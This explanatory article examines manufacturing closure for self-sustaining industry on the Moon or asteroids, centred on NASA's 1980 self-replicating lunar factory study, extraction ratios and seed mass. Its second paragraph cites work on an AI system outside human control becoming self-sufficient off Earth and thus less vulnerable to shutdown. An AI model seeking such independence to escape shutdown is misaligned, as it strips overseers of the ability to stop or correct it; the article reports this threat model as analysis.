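# Self-sustaining industry off Earth: manufacturing closure and the smallest workable seed

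## What would an industry off Earth have to make for itself?

A self-sustaining industry on the Moon or an asteroid would dig up local rock, turn it into metal, glass, power and machinery, and use the machinery to replace and enlarge itself, with no deliveries from Earth. Engineers use "closure" to mean the degree to which a manufacturing system can make its own components and supplies; a system with full closure imports nothing. Nobody has yet built a factory on another world, so the literature on closure consists of design studies, analogies and arithmetic. Much of its vocabulary comes from a 1980 NASA summer study, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), which worked out on paper how a lunar factory might build copies of itself.

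The question matters for AI because an AI system outside human control could keep running after supplies from Earth stopped only if it could replace its own equipment. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes self-sufficient AI as AI joined to factories, mines, chip plants and robots that need no human labor to keep growing. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, expects a move off Earth to come in stages, with early operations still dependent on Earth for precision components, special tools and spare parts. He argues that the system would become less vulnerable to shutdown as that dependence fell.

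### Replacing one excavator

NASA engineers at Kennedy Space Center have been developing a small digging robot called IPEx, in the 30-kilogram class. Schuler, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *ISRU Pilot Excavator (IPEx) Technology Readiness Level 5 Design Overview*, give its target as 10,000 kilograms of regolith in 11 days. Regolith is the loose layer of dust and broken rock that covers the Moon or an asteroid, and all NASA missions to date have dug up only tens of kilograms of it. IPEx is simple for a space robot. It has four wheels, no steering and no suspension, and it digs with hollow drums that carry scoops around the outside. Suppose one of the wheel motors fails and nobody on Earth will send another.

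The motor unit weighs about 0.85 kilograms. *Design & Testing of TRL5 IPEx Actuators* (Clark, Smith and colleagues, 2025) lists its parts: a brushless electric motor, Hall-effect sensors (small semiconductor devices that track the rotor by its magnetic field), a compact gearset, two kinds of ball bearing, a spring, shims, alloy screws and a dust seal made of Nomex, a heat-resistant synthetic fiber. The team also coated the bearings and gears of an earlier prototype with a thin film of vacuum-rated grease. The motor, sensors, gears and bearings came from five specialist manufacturers, each of which buys from its own suppliers.

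The housing of an electric motor is the easiest part to make, but it still requires metal ore, a furnace or an electrolytic cell, and a machine tool to cut the casting to size. The windings need wire, which is made by drawing metal through hard dies and coating it with insulation, usually a polymer that requires carbon and hydrogen. Ball bearings need hardened steel, grinding wheels, and gauges that can distinguish a round ball from a nearly round one. All precise manufacture depends on metrology, the science and practice of accurate measurement. The sensors and control chips need highly purified silicon and a plant that runs hundreds of process steps. Most of these operations also consume reagents, the chemicals used to carry out a process, such as an acid that dissolves ore or a gas that etches silicon. An industry with no imports has to recover its reagents after use or make more.

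Manufacturing equipment such as dies, grinding wheels and furnace linings also wears out. For full closure, *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (Ellery, 2016) therefore requires a factory to make all its own components and all the tools used to produce them.

According to NASA's study group, the list of parts an industry off Earth must make is finite only if making each part requires, on average, less than one new part that the system did not already have. If the average is one or more, the list grows without limit and closure is impossible. If the system starts with 100 kinds of part and each brings in r new kinds on average, the total comes to 100/(1 − r). The system needs 200 kinds of part when r is 0.5, 1,000 when r is 0.9, and 10,000 when r is 0.99. Designers therefore need to keep the average as far below one as they can, partly by using the same parts repeatedly. Schuler and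 colleagues did this with IPEx for reasons of budget and schedule, giving its motor units as many common parts as they could.

Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro, two engineers whom the NASA report cites, argued more generally that all existing machines consist of a finite number of kinds of part, which a finite number of machines can make using a finite number of operations. This is true, and it rules out an infinite regress of machines needed to make other machines, but it doesn't establish whether the numbers are as small as fifty or as large as five million.

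### The three kinds of closure

Full closure has three requirements. Matter closure means the system can obtain all its materials and make all its parts. Energy closure means it can generate enough power, in the right forms, to run all its processes. Information closure means it has the knowledge and control to run everything.

A system can have some kinds of closure and lack others. *The Next Evolution*, a chapter in a history of self-replicating machines, divides matter closure into the ability to shape every component and the ability to gather every raw material on site. A workshop with superb machine tools but no copper has only the first. Many lunar plans rely on teleoperation, in which a person or computer controls a machine from a distance, usually from Earth. A teleoperated factory might make all its own parts and power and still stop if it lost the signal, because it would lack information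 closure.

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) regard the spread of computer viruses as proof that full information closure is possible. This seems like weak evidence, because a virus copies a file on computers that people built and keep powered, whereas a lunar factory's software would have to detect a cracked furnace lining and arrange for a new one.

A system that falls short of full closure has to import something, and engineers call these imports vitamins. The analogy, as Freitas and Merkle explain it, is that humans can reproduce but must eat vitamin C, which most other vertebrates make in their own bodies. Vitamins are usually light and complex. NASA's examples were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, and the IPEx wheel unit fits the first two into less than a kilogram. Chips head most lists because a few ounces of them take many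 tons of equipment to produce, a point Freitas and Merkle quote from the engineer George Friedman.

Vitamins, the parts an industry must import, weigh so little that a system can look nearly closed by one measure and far from closed by another. Mass closure is the share of its own mass that a system can make, while parts closure is the share of the kinds of part. A lunar workshop that could make an excavator's frame, wheels, drums, arms and housings, which account for 27 of its 30 kilograms, would have 90 percent mass closure for that machine. The other three kilograms could easily contain most of the kinds of part, and the excavator would not work without them. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) accounts for this in its model of industrial growth by setting a separate condition for each class of goods, so that surplus steel cannot stand in for missing motors, solar cells, electronics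 or metrology. Many studies report mass closure because it governs launch costs, but it is a poor guide to whether an industry would survive once the launches ended.

The word "closed" can also be misread as meaning no exchange with the surroundings. The engineer Ewald Heer pointed out in 1980 that a system with no exchange at all could not build copies of itself without breaking the laws of thermodynamics. NASA's authors agreed and replied that industrial closure is different. Sunlight and raw rock still flow in, and waste heat and slag flow out, but these flows are local and the machines can manage them without help.

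The seed is the equipment first delivered from Earth, from which the rest of the industry grows. It might be a complete factory from the start, as in the 100-ton design of 1980, or something much cruder that cannot copy itself. In the second case, called bootstrapping, the crude equipment builds somewhat better equipment, which builds better equipment again, until the industry reaches closure. Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, compares bootstrapping to the settlement of new continents, where settlers built up native industry from local materials instead of carrying whole factories across the ocean. The settlers had somewhat easier conditions than those on the Moon, since they landed among air, water and timber and could mend things with their own hands. They also received ships for generations, and Metzger's plan likewise continues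 deliveries from Earth for decades while the local share grows.

### Self-copying machines and self-reproducing economies

Popular accounts tend to picture one robot building another, an image that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann's lectures of 1948 and 1949. Freitas and Merkle describe his "kinematic" model, which he left as an informal sketch. A machine with a memory tape sits in a "sea" of spare parts. Following the tape, it picks up parts, tests each one, throws back the wrong ones and joins the right ones until it has assembled a duplicate of itself. Then it copies the tape, gives the copy to the duplicate and switches the duplicate on. The tape serves both as instructions to follow and as data to copy, which removes the old objection that a self-copying machine would have to contain a description of itself, a description of that description, and so on forever. Eight kinds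 of elementary part might be enough, among them a girder, a "muscle" and an organ that fuses parts, though the whole machine might contain hundreds of thousands or even millions of parts.

Von Neumann's logic holds up, but he left out nearly everything that makes an industry hard. His machine had no source of energy and, as *From Idea to Reality* notes, no means of maintaining itself. Most importantly, it found its parts ready-made. He warned that choosing parts that were too large and too capable would define the problem away. NASA's team gave an extreme example, a robot that reproduces, under a loose enough definition, just by pushing a fuse into a second, otherwise finished robot.

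A claim that a machine copies itself means little until one knows what it started with. *More Recent Developments* reports that in 1967 the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse used the term *Rahmen*, or frame, for the surroundings a self-copying system relies on, and judged the system's autonomy by how elaborate a frame it needed. Von Neumann's frame was a stockroom of finished components, while a closed lunar industry would have to manage with rock and sunlight.

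A factory that copies itself is easily confused with one that makes its product from raw materials. Freitas and Merkle cite Henry Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit as an early case of nearly complete parts closure. Iron ore, coal, limestone, lumber and rubber went in, much of it from Ford's own mines and plantations, and cars came out. To reproduce itself, River Rouge would also have had to make blast furnaces, presses, gauges and the hundred miles of railroad inside its fence.

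An economy can reproduce its equipment even when no machine or factory in it can do so alone. A factory that makes lathes relies on machines and bearings from other factories, but together the factories can replace all their equipment. Friedman cited the factories of the United States as proof that this is possible, since more factories could hardly have come from anywhere else. The world economy is a cleaner example, because the United States imports a great deal. Critics have objected that such an economy includes its people. Freitas and Merkle answer that a system that produces all of its own structure counts as self-replicating regardless of who controls it. That definition is reasonable, but it doesn't solve the hard problem for an industry with no people on site, where machines would have to take over the manual work, visual inspection and most of the judgment.

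Off-Earth industry needs closure only in this collective sense. Its seed could be a mixed collection of machines that can't copy themselves individually, as long as together they could make more of everything in the collection. River Rouge is too small to qualify, and the world economy is far too large to launch. How small the collection could be is an open question, and NASA's report conceded that the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" was unknown.

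### The Moon and the asteroids

Most plans begin with the Moon because it is close. A radio signal takes about 2.5 seconds to get there and back. Metzger considers this delay manageable for many teleoperated tasks, though robots would need some automation for fine work.

Over most of the Moon's surface, the night lasts two weeks, so a solar-powered industry must store a great deal of energy or shut down. IPEx's designers do not require it to survive even one night. Nuclear reactors could supply power through the night. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, suggests that machines could build reactors like the Magnox, an early British type, from lunar resources.

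In a vacuum, ordinary lubricants evaporate and a machine can lose heat to the sky only by radiation, but industrial processes that need a vacuum would not have to create one. The Moon's gravity is one-sixth of Earth's, so a light excavator doesn't weigh enough to hold itself in place as it digs. IPEx turns its drums in opposite directions so that the digging forces largely cancel. Dust also gets into all moving parts. Clark and colleagues describe the space industry's usual protection as a labyrinth path, followed by a felt seal and then a lip of PTFE (Teflon).

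PTFE consists of carbon and fluorine, and lunar soil is poor in both. By NASA's averages for the lunar maria, the dark plains, seven elements make up more than 98 percent of the soil: oxygen, silicon, iron, calcium, aluminum, magnesium and titanium. Metzger holds that the Moon and the near-Earth asteroids together have all the raw resources an industrial supply chain needs, and he counts the ice near the lunar poles as a source of hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen. But an element can be present and still be hard to collect. Copper averages about 14 parts per million in mare soil, so a kilogram of it would take some 70 tons of soil even with perfect recovery.

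Asteroids vary more in composition. Some are rich in carbon and water-bearing minerals, some are stony, and a few are largely iron and nickel. A well-chosen asteroid might therefore supply what lunar soil lacks, but a poor choice could be worse than the Moon. Gravity on a body a kilometer across is tens of thousands of times weaker than on Earth, so a digging robot would have to anchor itself, and loose material would drift away when disturbed. On many asteroids, darkness lasts only a few hours at a time. Distance is the larger obstacle. A signal from Earth to the main belt, between Mars and Jupiter, takes from about twenty minutes to more than an hour round trip, which rules out steering a robot arm from Earth. Metzger therefore places the move to the belt late in the sequence, once the industry no longer depends much on teleoperation.

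## How is closure measured, and why are the last few percent so costly?

Engineers measure closure for a particular design and raw material, because whether lunar soil or asteroid rock is good enough depends on what the factory has to build from it. NASA's 1980 team split the measurement into three tests. A system has qualitative closure if it can make every part and material it uses, quantitative closure if it can make enough of each, and throughput closure if it can make them within the time the designers allow for building a copy.

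A design can pass one closure test and fail the next. Suppose a lunar workshop can make ball bearings and needs two hundred of them to build a copy of itself. If the soil it digs yields only enough carbon for fifty steel bearings, it has qualitative closure for bearings but not quantitative closure. If it has enough carbon but would take three years to make the bearings when the deadline is one year, it fails on throughput.

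### Looking for gaps

To apply the tests, NASA's team drew up eleven questions about a proposed factory. Can it assemble all its machines and their subassemblies, cut all the parts, extract all the materials and mine all the minerals? Can it also move, inspect, store, repair, control and power everything? Designers ask each question three times, once for each test. If the answer is "no" on either of the first two tests, they add a machine. If it is "no" on the third, they redesign a machine or accept a longer deadline. Every added machine has parts of its own, so they must ask the questions again. Once all the answers are "yes", they make another pass to remove surplus capacity. The team admitted the procedure was cumbersome. Freitas and Merkle compare it to writing a sentence that correctly counts its own letters, where correcting the number of e's changes the wording and upsets the other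 counts.

The procedure ends only if the list of parts converges, which requires each part to add fewer than one new part on average. That average can change from round to round. A factory's first lathe adds motors, bearings and cutting tools to the list, but a milling machine can share most of them, so a list that grows quickly at first may still converge.

*LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to NASA's 1980 report, tries this on paper for materials. It starts with the materials for structures, buildings, electronics and magnets, adds the chemicals needed to make them, then adds the chemicals needed to make those. The list stops growing at 18 elements, 12 minerals or mineral types and 11 other process chemicals, which is decent evidence that a list of materials can converge. Machine parts are a harder case because a single automatic valve adds a seal, a spring, an actuator and several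 sensors to the list.

### Kilograms of soil per kilogram of product

Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on work from the NASA study, put numbers on quantitative closure for chemical elements. Their measure is the extraction ratio, R, the kilograms of raw regolith that a factory processes for each kilogram of finished product. Each element n has a ratio of its own:

R_n = O_n / (E_n × I_n)

Here O_n is the element's share of the product by mass, I_n is its share of the soil, and E_n is the fraction of it that the chemical plant extracts. An element can have a high ratio because it is rare in the soil or because the product contains a lot of it.

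The ratio for the whole factory, R, depends on how the plant processes the soil. If it recovers one element from each batch and throws the rest away, R is the sum of the ratios for each element. If it passes the same soil through one extraction after another, R equals the highest single ratio, because the soil dug for that element contains enough of all the others. Freitas and Zachary assumed the second method.

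They then calculated how much closure a factory gets if it processes less soil than that. When R is at least R_n, the factory has all it needs of element n, and the element contributes its full share, O_n, to closure. When R is smaller, the element contributes O_n × R/R_n. Total closure is the sum of these contributions.

The example below is a product made of iron, aluminum and copper. The soil figures are NASA's averages for the lunar maria, and the plant extracts 93 percent of each element, as Freitas and Zachary assumed.

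| Element | Share of product | Share of soil | Soil needed per kg of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 80% | 13.2% | 6.5 kg |
| Aluminum | 19% | 6.8% | 3.0 kg |
| Copper | 1% | 14.4 parts per million | 747 kg |

With 3 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, the factory gets nearly all its aluminum but less than half its iron, and closure is 56 percent. With 6.5 kilograms, it gets all its iron too, and closure reaches 99.0 percent. Using 100 kilograms raises closure only to 99.1 percent, and getting all the copper takes 747 kilograms. Replacing the copper wire with slightly thicker aluminum wire would bring the requirement back to about 6.5 kilograms.

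Freitas and Zachary ran the same calculation for three products, all made from mare soil. The first contained 84 elements, in the proportions American industry consumed from 1972 to 1976, and reached full closure at an R of 2,984. The second, which they called "demandite", contained 28 elements and represented the nonfuel minerals Americans used in 1968. It reached full closure at an R of 1,631. The third was the 18-element lunar factory from the NASA study, which needed an R of only 45. But all three passed 90 percent closure at an R between 2 and 14.

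The American mix shows why the curve rises so fast and then flattens. Iron makes up 73 percent of the mix, and 6 kilograms of mare soil contain enough iron for a kilogram of product. The same kilogram contains only 5.55 milligrams of iodine, but mare soil holds just two parts per billion, which pushes R to 2,984. Leaving out the iodine would hardly lower R, because supplying the bromine takes 2,924 kilograms of soil, and antimony, lead and copper each take more than a thousand. Together these five elements make up less than 2 percent of the product.

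Some of that difficulty comes from using data on American industry in the 1970s, which put much of its lead into car batteries and gasoline, and much of its bromine into an additive for the same gasoline. A lunar factory would need neither in those quantities, so 2,984 is best read as the figure for copying that economy without redesigning anything.

The figure of 45 has the opposite weakness. NASA's team chose a trial R of 40, calculated how much of each element that would yield, and argued that these amounts, including 400 kilograms of nitrogen, would be enough for a 100-ton factory. Putting the 400 kilograms back into the formula as a requirement, with the more exact soil figure and the 93 percent extraction rate, gives 45. So the published result seems to be largely the team's starting assumption restated. It depends on the team's estimate that the amounts would be enough, which was not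 based on a full inventory of the factory.

The uniform 93 percent recovery rate is also optimistic, because iodine at two parts per billion is harder to extract from soil than iron. If a plant extracted only 9.3 percent of the iodine, the ratio would rise tenfold. Richer deposits would lower it, since the calculation assumes average soil.

The extraction ratio, R, also determines how hard the throughput test is to pass. With R at 40, a 100-ton factory that copies itself in a year has to process 4,000 tons of soil, for which NASA's team estimated 18 to 78 tons of chemical plant. With R at 2,984, it would have to process about 300,000 tons. If the chemical plant grew in proportion, it would weigh between 1,400 and 5,800 tons, many times more than the factory itself. If the plant stayed the same size, the copy would take about 75 years.

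Designers can avoid this by accepting partial closure. The NASA appendix lists four earlier designs with ratios between 1.1 and 1.7. These designs extract about half a dozen common elements, and the team did not expect them to exceed 60 to 90 percent closure. Freitas and Zachary thought it might often make more economic sense to stop at 90 or 95 percent and import the rest as vitamins, which works only as long as the shipments continue.

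### A ratio of 26,800 and a wait of 500 years

The same NASA appendix gives far worse figures for an 84-element system working on asteroid material: an R of 26,800, nine times the lunar value for the same elements, and a replication time of 500 years. The estimate comes from an earlier paper, *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980), which describes a hypothetical starship that lands a 443-ton seed on a small moon of a giant planet, where the seed grows into a factory that builds another starship.

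Freitas's earlier calculation added up the ratios of all the elements instead of taking the highest one. That accounts for only a small part of the difference, because lead alone contributes about 22,600. Freitas assumed that the moon in that calculation had the composition of an average asteroid, with 0.15 parts per million of lead, about a twentieth of the concentration in mare soil. Iodine, which determines the lunar figure, is twenty times more common in that assumed composition than on the Moon, so it is not a serious constraint there. The element that most limits a factory can therefore differ from one location to another.

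Freitas chose the 500 years as the time available for the seed to build the factory, rather than deriving it from the ratio, and then calculated how much equipment the job would take. The seed was to grow from 443 tons to about 346,000 tons, a nearly 800-fold increase. This implies a doubling time of about 52 years, meaning the industry would take that long to produce its own mass in new equipment. Neither the 500 years nor the 52 years is much use for forecasting how long an 84-element industry would need to copy itself, although the appendix is surely right that needing more rare elements slows growth.

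### Where "90 to 96 percent" came from

Two of the three studies cited as showing that 90 to 96 percent closure is attainable measured something quite different from a factory's ability to make itself. Writers on lunar industry often repeat this range. Freitas and Zachary gave it in 1981, NASA's report also gives it, and Freitas and Merkle repeated it in 2004. All three sources cite the same studies, which date from 1979 and 1980, and add that the range applies to "nonreplicating" manufacturing.

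*Extraterrestrial Processing and Manufacturing of Large Space Systems* (1979), a study by students and faculty at MIT's Space Systems Laboratory, presents a design for an orbiting factory that would build one solar power satellite a year. Each satellite would weigh about 100,000 tons and beam energy to Earth. The Moon would supply the metal and glass. In *Off Planet Industry* (1980), Smith, who managed the study, reports that 4,400 tons of the factory's yearly output would be materials and components from Earth. That leaves about 96 percent from the Moon, which is probably the source of the upper figure. Final assembly would add another 3,400 tons of components from Earth, lowering the lunar share to about 92 percent, which Smith rounds to 90.

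These percentages cover only the satellite. They leave out the factory, which had about sixty types of machine and a crew of 440 who would need 178 tons of supplies a year. They also leave out the lunar base that was to mine and refine the raw material, because the students assumed that metal would arrive as pure rods and slabs.

Measured closure depends heavily on which inputs a study assumes will be supplied. In the online posting *FYI*, a member of NASA's 1980 team listed a range of possible inputs for a self-copying machine: a hot plasma of all the natural elements, blocks of pure elements, rolled bars and wire, finished gears, or ready-made motors and computer chips. The MIT factory would have started with inputs from about the middle of this range.

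General Dynamics Convair's *Lunar Resources Utilization* (1979) reached 90 percent in a similar way. According to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS Built of Lunar Materials* (1984), the Convair engineers took a power satellite designed for manufacture on Earth, substituted lunar materials and made minor design changes until about 90 percent of the mass came from the Moon. A later satellite, designed for lunar materials from the start, raised the share above 99 percent. That would have saved launches, but it would not have brought a factory any closer to making its own machine tools.

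The label "nonreplicating" only partly fits the third study. O'Neill (1980), in *Recent Work on Use of Lunar Materials for SPS Construction*, summarizes workshops on a small system with a launcher on the Moon, a chemical plant and a machine shop in orbit. The shop would make parts for more launchers, chemical plants and machine shops. The participants calculated that the system could replicate about 90 percent of its own components by weight if the shop made only simple, heavy, repetitive components and all the electronics and high-precision machine parts came from Earth. A human crew would do the maintenance. Of the three figures, only this one measures mass closure in the sense that matters for a self-sustaining industry, but O'Neill's summary does not include the parts list behind it.

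### Four percentages for one machine

Mass closure and parts closure can differ widely, as they did for the excavator. Closure can also be measured in at least two other ways. Suppose a workshop can make the castings and fasteners for a 100-kilogram machine but has to import everything else. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is common in real machinery.

| Group of parts | Mass | Number of parts | Kinds of part | Value |
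|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castings and panels | 85 kg | 20 | 10 | $2,000 |
| Fasteners | 7 kg | 600 | 10 | $500 |
| Bearings, seals and sensors | 6 kg | 40 | 20 | $4,000 |
| Electronic components | 2 kg | 340 | 60 | $13,500 |
| **Share made locally** | **92%** | **62%** | **20%** | **12.5%** |

All four percentages are correct. The count of individual parts is the least informative, because a few hundred extra bolts would improve it. The share of kinds is closer to the qualitative test, since full closure requires 100 percent, but it counts a washer and a processor equally. Value is a crude guide to how much industry a part requires, since the price has to cover the specialized equipment and labor used to make it.

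The MIT study contains the same discrepancy. Its factory would take in roughly 150,000 tons of material a year, including what it wasted, and about 97 percent of that would come from the Moon. But five of the twelve kinds of input on Smith's list come from Earth, so the lunar share by kind is 58 percent. The five include components for the satellite's microwave transmitters and power converters, which the designers judged too difficult to make in space. They also include 21 tons of dopants, the traces of other elements that make silicon work as a solar cell.

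None of these counts includes materials a factory uses up without building them into anything, such as acid that leaks away. NASA's report accounts for these with the "Tukey ratio", the mass of outside supplies in a given period divided by the mass of all the inputs needed for replication. The ratio is zero for a system with full closure. A factory could make all its own parts and still have a ratio above zero because it had to keep bringing in hydrogen.

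Extraction ratios do not capture another reason the last few percent are costly. Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) points out that these are the hardest items to make, and counts even wire insulation among them. Glass fiber, ceramics and mica can replace the usual polymer, but they are brittle and heavy, and coating fine wire with them takes entirely different equipment.

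The equipment for making the missing parts can weigh far more than the parts themselves, as Friedman observed of chips. He noted that 96 percent closure would cut the material launched to the Moon by a factor of 25. But Freitas and Merkle estimate that a machine for making microchips weighs about 35,000 times as much as its product, and they make the generous assumption that a chip plant is a single machine of several tons. At a chip a minute, they calculate, the machine would produce its own weight in chips in about 24 days. Once running, it could easily supply a small factory, but the industry would have to ship or build it before having any chips of its own.

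## What did NASA's 1980 study design, and what did it show?

People in and around NASA had been discussing self-copying machines for about a year before the summer study. A workshop at Woods Hole in June 1979 reached favorable conclusions about them. Freitas and Zachary cite a lecture in San Francisco that September in which NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, was already using the figure of 100 tons.

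In a note printed with the study, W. E. Bradley recalls a member of the NASA Advisory Council complaining that the agency was timid, since "a lathe can produce a lathe, properly operated". Bradley replied that a lathe also needs a motor, a tool grinder and a supply of tool bits. He thought a better model was the Sprout-Waldron company in Muncy, Pennsylvania, which made farm and paper-industry machinery. It had a machine shop, a foundry, a woodworking shop, a drafting office and a toolroom that kept the machines in repair. Bradley judged that the whole complex, except perhaps the foundry, could duplicate itself with human help. He suggested replacing the workers with mobile manipulators that the shop would mostly build itself, although their chips and memories would have to come from outside.

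The study ran from June 23 to August 29, 1980, at the University of Santa Clara in California. NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education sponsored it to find out what machine intelligence could do for future space missions. Richard Laing led the replicating systems team, which included Georg von Tiesenhausen, Rodger Cliff and Robert Freitas. They asked what a machine system has to be able to do to copy itself, and whether it could do all of that on the Moon with lunar materials and known processes. Their chapter, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), proposes a factory that people could reprogram from Earth. The team designed it to run without people or remote operators because that was the harder technical problem, but accepted that workers on Earth could control it instead.

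### Unpacking the seed

The main design is a factory that grows outward from a seed. The seed lands on ground already mapped from orbit at one-meter resolution. Robots climb out, put up a small temporary solar array and set out three radio beacons. The beacons let each mobile machine work out its position to within a centimeter. The team preferred this to computer vision wherever possible.

Mining robots then level the site, and five paving robots make the floor. Each paving robot carries large mirrors that focus sunlight on the soil and melt it into basalt slabs, a meter square and 3 centimeters thick. Each robot makes about six slabs a day, so the five need a year to pave a disk 120 meters across. While they work, other robots move the computer to the center of the disk and begin putting up the solar canopy, followed by the chemical plant and the rest of the production equipment.

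This "first year" is a working year, which equals two calendar years in NASA's growth table, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the lunar night. All the yearly rates in the design need the same correction.

Once the factory is running, two front loaders dig soil to a depth of 2 or 3 meters. They haul about 4,000 tons of it to the chemical plant each working year and return with slag to fill the pit. The plant uses an electric field to separate the minerals in a liquid, then dissolves them in hydrofluoric acid to extract metals and silica. The fabrication section casts and cuts parts, with separate equipment for electronics. Assembly robots fetch the parts from a warehouse, fit them together and inspect the result. Mobile robots install the new machines at the edge of the disk or use them for repairs.

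The central computer schedules all this work. A light roof of solar cells, 3 or 4 meters above the floor, supplies the electricity and expands with the factory. The team also left wedge-shaped corridors in from the rim so that trucks could still reach the machinery inside as the disk grew.

### Adding up to 100 tons

NASA's summary table gives these masses for a seed that can make 100 tons of its own components in a working year:

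| Part of the seed | Mass in tons |
|---|---|
| Radio beacons | 1 |
| Five paving robots | 12 |
| Two mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical plant | 15.3–76.4 |
| Casting and machining equipment | 0.1–20.4 |
| Electronics fabrication | 3 |
| Assembly robots, warehouse and vehicles | 2.1–3.2 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |
| **Published total** | **63.1–145.6** |

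The other rows add up to the published total of 63.1 to 145.6 tons, so that total leaves out the electronics equipment. An appendix lists that equipment at 7 tons, not 3. Adding 7 tons raises the total to about 70 to 153 tons.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the chemical plant, for which the chemistry appendix gives a mass of 18 to 78 tons. The team calculated that range by multiplying the required flow of soil, 0.13 kilograms a second, by the plant mass per unit of flow in several earlier studies, not by listing tanks and pumps. Those ratios differed by a factor of about four.

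The chemical plant also accounts for most of the power range, which runs from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, with a nominal value of 1.7. The size of the solar canopy provides a check on these figures. It covers about 11,300 square meters and would receive at most 16 megawatts of sunlight, when the Sun is overhead. Cells with 15 percent efficiency, which the team assumed for its other design, would convert that to 2.4 megawatts of electricity. That is enough for the nominal 1.7 megawatts, but supplying 11.5 would take cells more than 70 percent efficient. The team thought the low end more likely because its wet chemistry needs less energy than furnace methods.

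The team chose 100 tons partly because NASA could foresee launching that much, which the team described as very roughly the lunar payload of four Apollo missions. The chemical equipment was another reason not to go much smaller. The lunar-resources researcher David Criswell had advised that below about 1,000 kilograms, an acid plant's mass would no longer fall in proportion to its output. The design already used two plants of 1,250 kilograms each, so a much smaller seed might have forced the designers to rethink the whole factory.

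The team also compared two earlier estimates: the seed of Freitas's interstellar probe, which NASA's report gives as 433 tons and Freitas's own paper as 443, and a range of 15 to 107 tons for lunar factories that could copy only part of themselves. The team called 100 tons an intermediate trial value, but it lies near the top of the second range. At that weight, a factory that copied all of itself would be no heavier than the heaviest of those that copied only a part.

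The team assumed a total of 100 tons, sized many of the machines to fit, and then tested the assumption by adding up the parts. For instance, it made the paving robots just heavy enough to pave the disk in a year. The test could have failed, since the parts might have added up to 1,000 tons. But the total depends on very rough inputs, and the team called its numbers "only crude estimates" and the design a proof of principle.

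### A factory that copies itself whole

The study's second design came from work by von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Each factory builds complete duplicates of itself on neighboring sites instead of spreading outward. One section turns soil into bars, sheets and ingots, and a second turns these into parts. The parts go either to a production hall, which makes useful goods, or to a "universal constructor", which makes new factories. The constructor has a fixed station that loads parts and issues commands, and mobile units that drive to the new site and assemble the factory. When a copy is complete, the station transfers the control instructions to it.

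Each factory makes three copies of itself and then switches to making goods. If each makes all three at once, there are 40 factories after three generations (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). In another plan, each makes them one after another, and there are 326 factories after nine cycles.

This factory is far larger than the 100-ton seed. The team expected it to need gigawatts of power and assumed a solar plant covering tens of square kilometers, having rejected a single nuclear plant as too massive and too hard to copy. Even one gigawatt is nearly 600 times the nominal power of the growing factory, so the 100-ton figure should not be applied to both designs.

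Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro also proposed developing the technology on Earth in four phases. In the first, a robot arm assembles a duplicate of itself from supplied parts, and the duplicate has to assemble another. In the second, the robots also make other products. In the third, they receive only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and have to make their own parts and the machines that make those parts. In the fourth, they receive only minerals and soil. The team estimated that a first demonstration would take about five years and cost $5 million to $50 million in 1980 dollars, but in it robots would assemble robots from ready-made subassemblies, not from raw materials.

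### A million parts, thirty seconds each

The team needed some reason to think that the growing factory could make its own parts. It estimated that industry used about 300 distinct fabrication techniques and picked four for the seed:

- Plaster casting makes most shaped parts, chiefly in aluminum.
- Vapor deposition lays down thin sheets of metal, for mirrors, solar cells and wire.
- Extrusion draws melted basalt into fibers for insulation.
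- Laser machining cuts, welds and finishes whatever needs more accuracy.

The study next estimated the casting workload. An airliner-sized aircraft has about 100,000 parts averaging a kilogram each, and a car has 3,000 to 4,500 parts averaging perhaps half a kilogram. The team assumed an average of only 0.1 kilograms, which gives a 100-ton seed a million parts. An aluminum part of that mass is about 3 centimeters across, so a one-square-meter casting bay using a tenth of its area would hold 100 at a time. Making a million parts in a year would take 10,000 rounds of casting, or one every 52 minutes. The casting robot would have about 30 seconds, on average, to shape the mold for each part.

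The robot would press ready-made patterns into wet plaster or, where it had no pattern, carve the mold. The team assumed that the seed would contain 1,000 copies of each kind of part, which meant 1,000 kinds and a 100-kilogram pattern library. With 100 copies of each, there would be 10,000 kinds, a one-ton library, and a much greater chance that at least one kind would need a fifth process.

The 30-second figure shows that a single robot might keep up with the volume of casting if nearly everything were simple and nothing went wrong, but it is little evidence of parts closure. To demonstrate closure, the team would have had to list every part of every machine and show that the factory could make each one. The team had no such list. It estimated that compiling and analyzing one would take tens of thousands of hours of work for even the simplest system, and said that a rigorous demonstration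 was beyond the study's scope.

The team instead offered a general list of ordinary machine parts, including bolts, shafts, springs, wires, seals and hoses. It argued that parts closure was plausible if the four processes could make everything on the list. But the processes work mainly in aluminum, iron, basalt and ceramics, none of which is an obvious material for a flexible hose or a soft seal. The list also omits valves and sensors, although the acid-processing system alone has 111 pipe junctions that each need at least one automatic valve. The argument also excludes electronics. The case for parts closure is therefore much weaker than the case for materials closure, for which the team at least kept tracing the chemicals required until it found no new ones to add.

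Metzger's 2016 paper cites the study for a 100-ton factory with only 80 percent closure, while NASA's report argues that full materials closure is achievable and sizes the seed to make all of its own components. The 80 percent figure cannot describe the design the team intended. It may be a later judgment of what such a factory would manage in practice, and it could well be right. But the team had no parts list, so it could not calculate an overall percentage, and neither 80 nor 100 percent is a result of the 1980 study.

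### From one factory to a million tons a year

The study's growth figures are its most quoted. After a working year of unpacking, the seed makes 100 tons of new equipment a year, equal to its own mass. If every factory builds a copy of itself, the number of factories doubles each working year. By the end of the tenth working year, there are 512 factories, which together produce 51,200 tons a year.

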